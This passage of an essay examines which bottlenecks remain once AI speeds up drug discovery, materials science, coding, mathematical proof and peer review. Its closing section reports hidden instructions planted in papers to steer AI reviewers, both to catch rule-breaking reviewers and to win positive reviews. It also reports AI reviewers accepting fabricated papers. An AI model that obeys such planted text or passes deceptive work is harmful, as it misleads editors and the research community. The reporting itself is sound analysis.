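| Phase II | About 40 per cent | 29 per cent (PitchBook) or about 40 (Boston Consulting Group) |
| Phase III | No record yet | |

There are too few results to tell whether AI has helped in phase II, and the answer depends on which estimate of the usual success rate is right. PitchBook warned that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. If that refers to phase II, a 40 per cent success rate means four successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 12 and 74 per cent.

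This pattern fits the predictive-validity argument. Drugs often fail phase I because of a property of the molecule, such as toxicity, and software has become good at designing molecules. Phase II failures more often happen because the idea about the disease was wrong. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives the example of Verge Genomics, whose AI-identified candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

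Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, is a test of both parts because AI picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says it chooses a candidate for preclinical testing in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. That saves one to three years. Bilodeau puts the whole process at up to 15 years, so by Amdahl's law the saving makes it at most a quarter faster.

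The trials have gone at the ordinary pace. In the phase IIa trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. But the trial ran from April 2023 to August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities, so most of the 16 months went on finding patients and starting their treatment. On the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the rise exceeds the smallest change that patients would notice, roughly 80 millilitres.

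That is encouraging but far from conclusive. AJMC reports margins of error of 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo. The groups therefore differ by about 119 millilitres, give or take 130, so the difference could be due to chance. The quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive".

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in its phase III trial had received a dose. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, and its main measure, according to Respiratory Therapy, is the yearly rate at which they lose lung capacity. Better drug design cannot shorten that year of follow-up.

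Insilico calls this the first phase III trial of a drug made with generative AI, but GB-0895, an antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI, had entered phase III the previous December, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further along. Dermatology Times reports that Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger used AI-assisted design to fit it to its target, the enzyme TYK2. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports a trial against Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target. After 16 weeks, zasocitinib had cleared the skin completely in 35 per cent of patients, compared with 14 per cent for Sotyktu. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according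 to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

Both GB-0895 and zasocitinib act on targets that earlier drugs had already shown to matter in patients. This is the best predictive evidence there is, and it meant the main thing left to improve was the molecule, which is where software helps most. If rentosertib succeeds, it will be better evidence that AI can also choose targets, though one success could be luck.

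### How the COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

The COVID-19 vaccines are the usual example of how fast medicine can move. Moderna's went from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the United States in 342 days:

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 | 0.6 per cent |
| Making the first batch and preparing the trial | 13 January – 16 March | 63 | 18 per cent |
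| Trials in people | 16 March – 30 November | 259 | 76 per cent |
| FDA review | 30 November – 18 December | 18 | 5 per cent |

Instant design would have saved two days. Design was that quick only because researchers had already spent decades learning to use messenger RNA and several years working out how to hold the spike protein of related coronaviruses in the right shape.

Trials took most of the time, even though Moderna ran them partly in parallel. Normally a company finishes one phase, studies the results and then decides whether to pay for the next. Moderna began phase II in May and phase III in July while it was still following the earlier volunteers. It also mass-produced doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, which didn't shorten the trials but let vaccination begin within days of authorisation.

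Public money made the gamble possible. The US government committed about $950 million to Moderna's development work and another $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. It made similar bets on other companies and lost some of them. Sanofi and GSK, which had a contract worth up to $2.1 billion, had to reformulate their vaccine after it produced a weak immune response in older people.

The pandemic also sped up the trials. Phase III had 30,000 volunteers and could end only when enough of them had caught the disease. By the final analysis 196 had, 11 of whom had received the vaccine. If infections had been a tenth as common, collecting the same number of cases would have taken roughly ten times as long or ten times as many volunteers. More money could not have shortened other waits: the two doses were four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data after the second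 dose for half of the volunteers.

The 18-day review was for emergency use. Full approval came in January 2022, five months after Moderna completed its application. For an ordinary new drug, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six if it gives the drug priority.

### Regulation and what trials find out

Even an instant decision would therefore save less than a year of a development process that can take 15 years. Regulators slow drug development much more through the evidence they demand, but demanding less wouldn't necessarily produce more useful drugs. Well over half of the candidates that enter phase II fail there, so without those trials doctors would be prescribing many drugs that don't work.

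Regulators have tried accepting evidence that takes less time to collect. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a cancer drug can be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 such approvals for more than five years, and 20 of them had shown a benefit to survival or quality of life in later trials. Some of the others still may. But tumour shrinkage is itself a limited predictor of these benefits, and relying on it moves part of the checking from before approval to after it. A better early measure would let regulators shorten trials with less risk, so the limit is partly scientific, even though it looks institutional.

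### Predicted crystals

Materials don't need a phase II trial or a regulator's approval before someone can make them, so candidate materials might get further than candidate drugs. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023), by Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described GNoME, a system that predicts whether a crystal is stable, meaning it would not break down into other compounds. GNoME found 381,000 new candidates, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures.

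A stable crystal may be impossible to make by any known route, or useless once made. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, reviewed the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium.

The same week as GNoME, a team at Berkeley presented the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays, while software plans the recipes and interprets the results. In 17 days the A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds, and the team reported success with 41. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

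Their main objection was that the predictions ignored disorder by assuming that each element keeps to its own places in the crystal. In real materials, two similar elements often share the same places at random, and the X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can look almost alike. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but validation had become the bottleneck because the automatic analysis was not good enough to identify the products.

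### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories have done better when they can directly measure what they are trying to improve. In 2025 a group at MIT described CRESt, a system that combines AI models with robots. Over three months it explored more than 900 mixtures of elements and ran 3,500 tests in search of a cheaper fuel-cell catalyst. The best one gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tried over 36,000 recipes for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40 per cent. In both cases the test measures something very close to the goal, so ρ is near 1 and running more tests helps find better candidates. Even so, a catalyst that performs well in the laboratory may not last for years in a vehicle.

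Drug laboratories can speed up their tests too, but mostly by reorganising physical work. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced in 2026 that it could get experimental data on an AI-designed drug in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its system designs drugs. To get data that quickly, the company built its own mouse facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

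Choosing a faster test can also reduce predictive validity. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed testing treatments for a common cause of blindness on cells taken directly from the retina and fed the natural debris they clear away in the eye. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay pointed out that the laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker and easier to get.

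## What limits software output once AI writes the code?

Software avoids many of the delays that slow drug development. Developers can test a program in minutes and copy it for free, and most programs don't need a regulator's approval. If making the early steps cheaper quickly leads to more finished products in any field, it should do so in software. AI tools now write much of the code at many companies, and researchers have begun to measure how much more finished software this produces.

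### From a line of code to a release

Each software project has a repository, where the team keeps its files of code. Developers save related changes as a **commit**, a labelled step that they can undo later. To add commits to a shared program, they open a **pull request** to ask colleagues to look at the changes. In **code review**, a colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections and then accepts (merges) or rejects them. From time to time, the team packages the program as a numbered release, which people will use only if they find it and want it.

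*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at each of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

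The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many may have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the percentage increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
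|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests opened | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | Not estimated | 30 |

The paper's headline figures come from adding up the columns. Commits rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with interactive agents added, and 180 per cent with all three kinds of tool, but projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

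The 30 per cent rise in releases includes nothing from autonomous agents. These agents cannot publish releases themselves, and Demirer and colleagues did not estimate whether the agents' work leads developers to release more. Leaving the agents out of both figures gives a fairer comparison, but the gap is still wide, with 145 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases. The release gain also varied by tool, from about zero for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's interactive agents to 29 per cent for Claude Code's users, perhaps because different kinds of developer chose each tool.

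### An elasticity of one quarter

Demirer and colleagues treat each step as combining the output of the step before with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor of A and the effort stays the same, then

gain at the next step = (θ · A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the constant-elasticity function again, applied once per step. θ is the percentage by which a step's output rises when the previous step delivers 1 per cent more, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. They fitted both to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. The fit gave θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. A σ this far below 1 means code and human effort are strong complements.

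With 3.28 times as many lines, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three steps later, 1.09 times as many releases. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5 per cent, instead of 9.1. On these numbers, autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the increase in releases that faster coding alone could. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, so they must have helped with later steps too.

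The estimate is rough, with two parameters fitted to five results from a 2022 tool. If developers put some of the time they saved into testing and review, σ is probably even lower. A count of releases can also miss a gain, because a team on a fixed monthly schedule may put twice as much into each release.

### More apps, but no more downloads

Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the spring of 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, monthly new apps ended a long decline at about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions also increased, though that rise began in 2024.

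Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, using ratings instead for Apple's store, which doesn't publish downloads. The totals stayed roughly flat on the two phone stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new apps on Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

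The paper concludes that users are not switching to new apps that suit them better, because if they were, more of those apps would find at least a small audience. But the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as the share falls. If 14 per cent of 100,000 new apps a month reach ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps, compared with at most 10,500 when the share was 21 per cent and there were up to 50,000 new apps a month. The comparison is rough because the shares and counts don't cover exactly the same months, but some users may well have found a niche app they prefer.

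### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

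| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Share with an automated review | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Share merged | 91 per cent | 85 per cent |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline in the tenth month. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI's share of the increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold gain to the tools. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, and could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated.

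Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Based on the table, people commented on an estimated 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. If the company had kept that share at 39 per cent, the same amount of reviewing would have supported 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1.

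Human review looks like a bottleneck that the company relieved by letting more pull requests skip it. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold reached 114 hours at the peak and was still 73 in 2026. The threshold for all merged pull requests also rose in 2025 but then fell back, because fewer of them went through human review. In Goldratt's terms, the company changed a rule instead of adding capacity. The change was a real gain if the skipped reviews had seldom caught anything important.

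The evidence on that is reassuring but thin. The merge rate is weak evidence, because an automated reviewer that approves too readily would also keep it high. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But a developer reverts a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo it rather than patch it. Revert rates therefore miss security holes that nobody has found, duplicated code that will make later work harder, and working features that no customer wanted. They also don't measure whether anyone at the company still understands the program. Even at a steady revert rate, faults increase when volume rises. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

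*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five autonomous agents with human ones in popular open-source repositories. The agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than the human code and was no more likely to contain patterns associated with security faults. This may be because people give agents small, well-defined tasks.

### Can software do the reviewing?

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find bugs. They asked AI models to review 1,800 past code changes, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. On the 1,000 open-source changes, the best model identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9 per cent of the time, up from a best score of 47.7 per cent five months earlier.

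That model also found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed and that were found only after merging. An automated reviewer can therefore partly substitute for more human reviewers. It did less well on large or mixed changes, and models' performance dropped by up to 25.5 per cent on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowing the rest of the project. Demirer expects a similar limit. He told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that AI can clear bottlenecks as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

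Finding bugs is also only part of a review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-written code, and 22 per cent found it easier. Forty-nine per cent said that authors who could not explain their own changes had become more common, while 26 per cent said they had become less common. An automated reviewer can point out a fault in such a change, but it can't find out what the change was for from an author who doesn't know.

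Most respondents who used AI for reviewing said it made their reviews faster and better. Yet they had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't use it, most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. This doesn't show that the tools are useless, but they had not removed the backlog. Developers rated having authors check the AI's work before asking for a review as one of the most helpful remedies, since it lets the existing reviewers get through more code.

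Some organisations no longer consider human review necessary. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, requires human review of every pull request. So whether review limits output depends partly on how much risk an organisation will accept.

### Why did so little of the extra code reach users?

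Slow human review explains less of the gap between gains in code written and gains in releases than the GitHub study suggests. The study counted pull requests when developers opened them, before any colleague had reviewed them. With autocomplete, the gain was 228 per cent in lines of code, 11 per cent in pull requests and 10 per cent in releases. With interactive agents, the corresponding gains were 741, 65 and 20 per cent. Most of the shrinkage therefore happened while developers were still sorting, testing and correcting their own code. A study of one company by He and colleagues provides better evidence that review by colleagues can limit output.

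Some of the extra code may have been worth little. Demirer and colleagues accept that agents write wordy code, which would inflate the counts of lines and files. But wordiness can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases, and commits did not get smaller after adoption.

A lack of demand explains the flat downloads better than it explains the missing releases, since developers often learn that nobody wants an app only after releasing it. People don't have more attention to give when more apps are on offer. But download counts also miss programs that organisations build for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. In US national accounts, by contrast, software that firms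 write for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent of software investment between 2022 and 2025. But the accounts value this software by what developers are paid, so they would not show the same staff producing more.

Time probably matters too. The release gain from interactive agents was still growing during the 30 weeks after adoption, and the company in the other study took ten months to double its output. The tools have also improved. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the gain in commits rose sharply when a stronger model arrived in November 2025, near the end of the data, so the estimates describe tools that were out of date by late 2026.

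Developers who adopt AI may have been about to work harder anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits, much less than the 109 per cent for interactive agents. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, compared the same 16,223 Microsoft engineers across different weeks. For the same coding time, the engineers completed 40.5 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks without it. Microsoft sells Copilot, but the result is close to the one from the company that ordered a doubling.

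A randomised trial would give better evidence, but such trials have become hard to run. METR found that AI slowed experienced developers by 20 per cent in early 2025, but judged its next trial unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026).

Enthusiasm among adopters would inflate the gains at every step, so it doesn't by itself explain why they shrink. A different kind of selection could, because the release figures cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and these are probably busier than average. Interactive agents raised commits by 62 per cent among the busiest quarter of developers, compared with 109 per cent overall, so the like-for-like gap may be closer to 62 per cent for commits against 20 per cent for releases. The gains still shrank from step to step when the study estimated them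 separately by level of activity.

Public data from late 2026 show the same contrast on a larger scale. According to Malo and colleagues, GitHub users credited an AI tool in 16.5 million public commits in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. Since agents arrived in February 2025, the number of new packages (reusable pieces of code) has grown by 23 per cent a year on Python's main registry and by 123 per cent on Rust's. The comparison is loose because habits of crediting AI have also changed.

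The Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other commercial programs, shows that a project can produce a lot of code quickly and still be far from finished. Its contributors and their AI agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work, but according to the project's own roadmaps, the typical program is 50 per cent ready for real work.

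## Can checking keep up when AI produces proofs and papers?

Mathematical research is almost entirely thinking, writing and checking. It doesn't require laboratories, customers or regulatory approval. If machines can easily do the thinking, mathematics should be one of the first fields to show what becomes scarce next.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that an unreleased model wrote them, mostly in response to a single prompt. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it made progress on about one in eleven.

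Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. A mathematician can easily spend a year on one such problem.

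Reading is much slower. If an expert needed a week for each paper, the 722 papers would take more than 14 years of full-time work, and only a few people in the world are qualified to read some of them. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at this level. These 17 papers make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but that figure includes only mistakes found within four days.

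### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a **proof assistant**, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The three withdrawn papers did not include any.

A number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. To prove in Lean that two even numbers add up to an even number, one writes them as 2j and 2k, cites a library theorem to rewrite 2j + 2k as 2(j + k), and then applies the definition of "even". Lean checks that the cited theorem permits that step. *Theorem Proving in Lean* explains that every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately on basic axioms. A second program can check the finished proof independently. These checks are the same whether a person or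 an AI wrote the proof, and however they came up with it.

Until recently, translating proofs into such code was the bottleneck. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. After several years, the 12 referees were still only 99 per cent certain the proof was right. Formalising it then took about 20 work-years, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines of code, five times as many as Mathlib, the library that more than 700 people have built for Lean. Buzzard, who had been formalising a different proof of the same theorem, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

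Ordinary mathematicians can now do this too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how to check one's own papers in Lean with a subscription to a leading AI model. AI has therefore made this kind of checking much cheaper while also increasing the number of proofs to check.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can confirm only the statement that somebody wrote in code. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's own argument for fourth powers, which covers those cases,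 but the result would be a much weaker theorem.

According to Xena, about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

The time it takes to check a statement varies widely. Leech and colleagues mention a result about the Riemann zeta function that takes nine lines to state and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. The company Axiom has formalised a much harder case, the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The file with its statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and a person would have to read about 5,600 of them to be sure what the theorem means.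 Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

Buzzard regards the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because the theorem says the list is complete. If one definition were wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. This reasoning doesn't rule out a statement that is true but weaker than intended.

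Some technical limits also remain. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he had to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic. Lean has also had a fault in the part meant to guarantee correctness. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large formalisation effort but warn that a hurried one would probably do lasting damage. Wrong definitions are an obvious way to cause such damage, because every later theorem that uses one will also be about the wrong thing.

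### The Yang–Mills committee

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. Proving existence is the first half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Lausson (2026) reports in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only five physicists were allowed to read the proof at first.

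On 3 November, the five said they were checking that the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched standard physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). By 12 November they had affirmed the Lean version, but the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

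A computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. Douglas and colleagues later said the difficulty was finding out "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. More computing on the original statement would not have revealed the gap.

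The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof is just as valid if somebody else had the main idea first. But mathematicians get jobs and grants partly through credit, so someone has to trace where the ideas came from. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported similar complaints from mathematicians about OpenAI's earlier results. For its October release, the company set up rules for revisions and citations and promised to cite better (OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

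Part of the delay in the Yang–Mills case came from the committee's decision to hold material briefly before publication, which it thought was useful. Many people objected, and the committee accepted that such a policy should come from an open discussion among physicists. On 25 November it released everything it was still holding, with a note that it had not yet assessed the material. This ended the wait for the documents but didn't speed up the checking. The committee was also receiving Yang–Mills proofs from other people, could not promise to review them all, and planned to recruit more experts.

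Even a correct and properly credited proof is of little use to mathematicians who don't understand it. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse*, computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could do many new things with them, some practical. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

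But human understanding may not limit further proofs. Four other papers in the release already cite the zeta-function result, so the model can build on its own work before any person has understood it. This makes formal checking more valuable, because a mistake in one paper spreads to those that rely on it. The sign error in October invalidated two papers besides the one where it occurred.

### More papers for the same reviewers

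Most research has nothing like Lean. Journals, conferences and funders rely on **peer review**, in which other researchers read and judge papers and grant applications, usually without pay.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied about two million papers that researchers posted online between 2018 and mid-2024. They used word patterns to detect AI-assisted abstracts and treated an author's first such abstract as the date of adoption. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted AI, adopters then posted more papers:

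| Site | Main fields | Increase in papers per author |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36 per cent |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 53 per cent |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 60 per cent |

Researchers may have turned to AI because they already had several papers to write up, so some of this increase might have happened anyway. The data end before AI agents could carry out much of an analysis, so the effect is probably larger today.

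The same study found that polished writing was no longer a sign of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal later if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Editors who used to reject badly written papers quickly now have to read further.

Some of the growth comes from low-quality papers. In *Explosion of Formulaic Research Articles*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers that each link one factor to one disease using NHANES, a free US health survey. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Anyone who tests hundreds of pairs will find some links by chance. When the team corrected for this in 28 of the papers, all about depression, only 13 links were still statistically significant. The team suspected that AI had helped mass-produce the papers but could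 not prove it.

The load on reviewers is heaviest at AI conferences, where researchers publish much of their work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of that growth comes from more people entering the field, and it began before chatbots were common. Another conference, ICLR, collected about 75,800 reviews for its 2026 meeting. If each took three hours, together they took more than 100 years of full-time work.

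Funders face the same problem. The European Union's main postdoctoral fellowship scheme received 17,058 applications in 2025, 65 per cent more than in 2024, though cuts to American science may explain part of the rise. If the number of grants stays the same, reviewers have 65 per cent more applications to assess for each grant awarded. Qian and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding*, examined grant applications from two American universities along with all published awards. Proposals with more AI-written text were more similar to recently funded projects, and were more likely to succeed at the National Institutes of Health but not at the National Science Foundation.

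### Limits, fees and penalties

Most institutions have responded by restricting submissions. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, saying AI had made them quick to write. A year later, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included news of a "preprint cap" at arXiv.

NIH now limits each researcher to six applications a year, after it found some people submitting more than 40 in a single round. Few researchers reach six, so the rule stops extreme cases but barely reduces the total. In 2026, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 for each paper beyond an author's first and put the money toward reviewing. Such a fee discourages weak papers only if the authors pay it themselves, and it would hardly deter a well-funded laboratory.

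These measures save reviewers' time but can turn away good work. A cap on proposals limits a researcher with eight sound ideas as much as one with eight AI-generated proposals.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

Many reviewers already use AI, with or without permission. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the 2026 reviews for ICLR, an AI conference, without human help. ICML, another AI conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026 because reviewers who had submitted them had used AI in their reviewing after agreeing not to. The organisers caught them by hiding instructions in the papers under review that made AI add telltale phrases to its reviews.

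People who think AI can remove the limit on checking point to its speed and to the errors it finds. The AAAI conference gave every paper in its 2026 main review an AI review alongside the human ones. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, and in a survey authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones for technical accuracy (Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Those ratings may not match how accurate the reviews were. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy more directly by having experts examine 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers. The experts confirmed 83 per cent of them, all of which human reviewers had let through.

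AI can also help the reviewers a conference already has. In 2025, ICLR ran a randomised trial on about 20,000 reviews, in which an AI suggested improvements to vague or mistaken comments. Twenty-seven per cent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and independent readers preferred the revised versions. The suggestions improved the reviews but did not reduce the number that people had to write.

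AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI that helped write the paper. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

How many AI reviewers are worth having depends on how often they miss the same errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 errors. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the second would catch 16 of the 20 that the first missed, leaving 4. If the second misses 12 of those 20, three times as many errors remain, and each additional reviewer of the same kind will help less than the one before.

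AI reviewers can also be easy to deceive. In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had an AI write papers with made-up results, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of them. The reviewers often noticed signs of fabrication but still gave a passing score, so one remedy might be for editors to act on the warnings and ignore the scores. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive.

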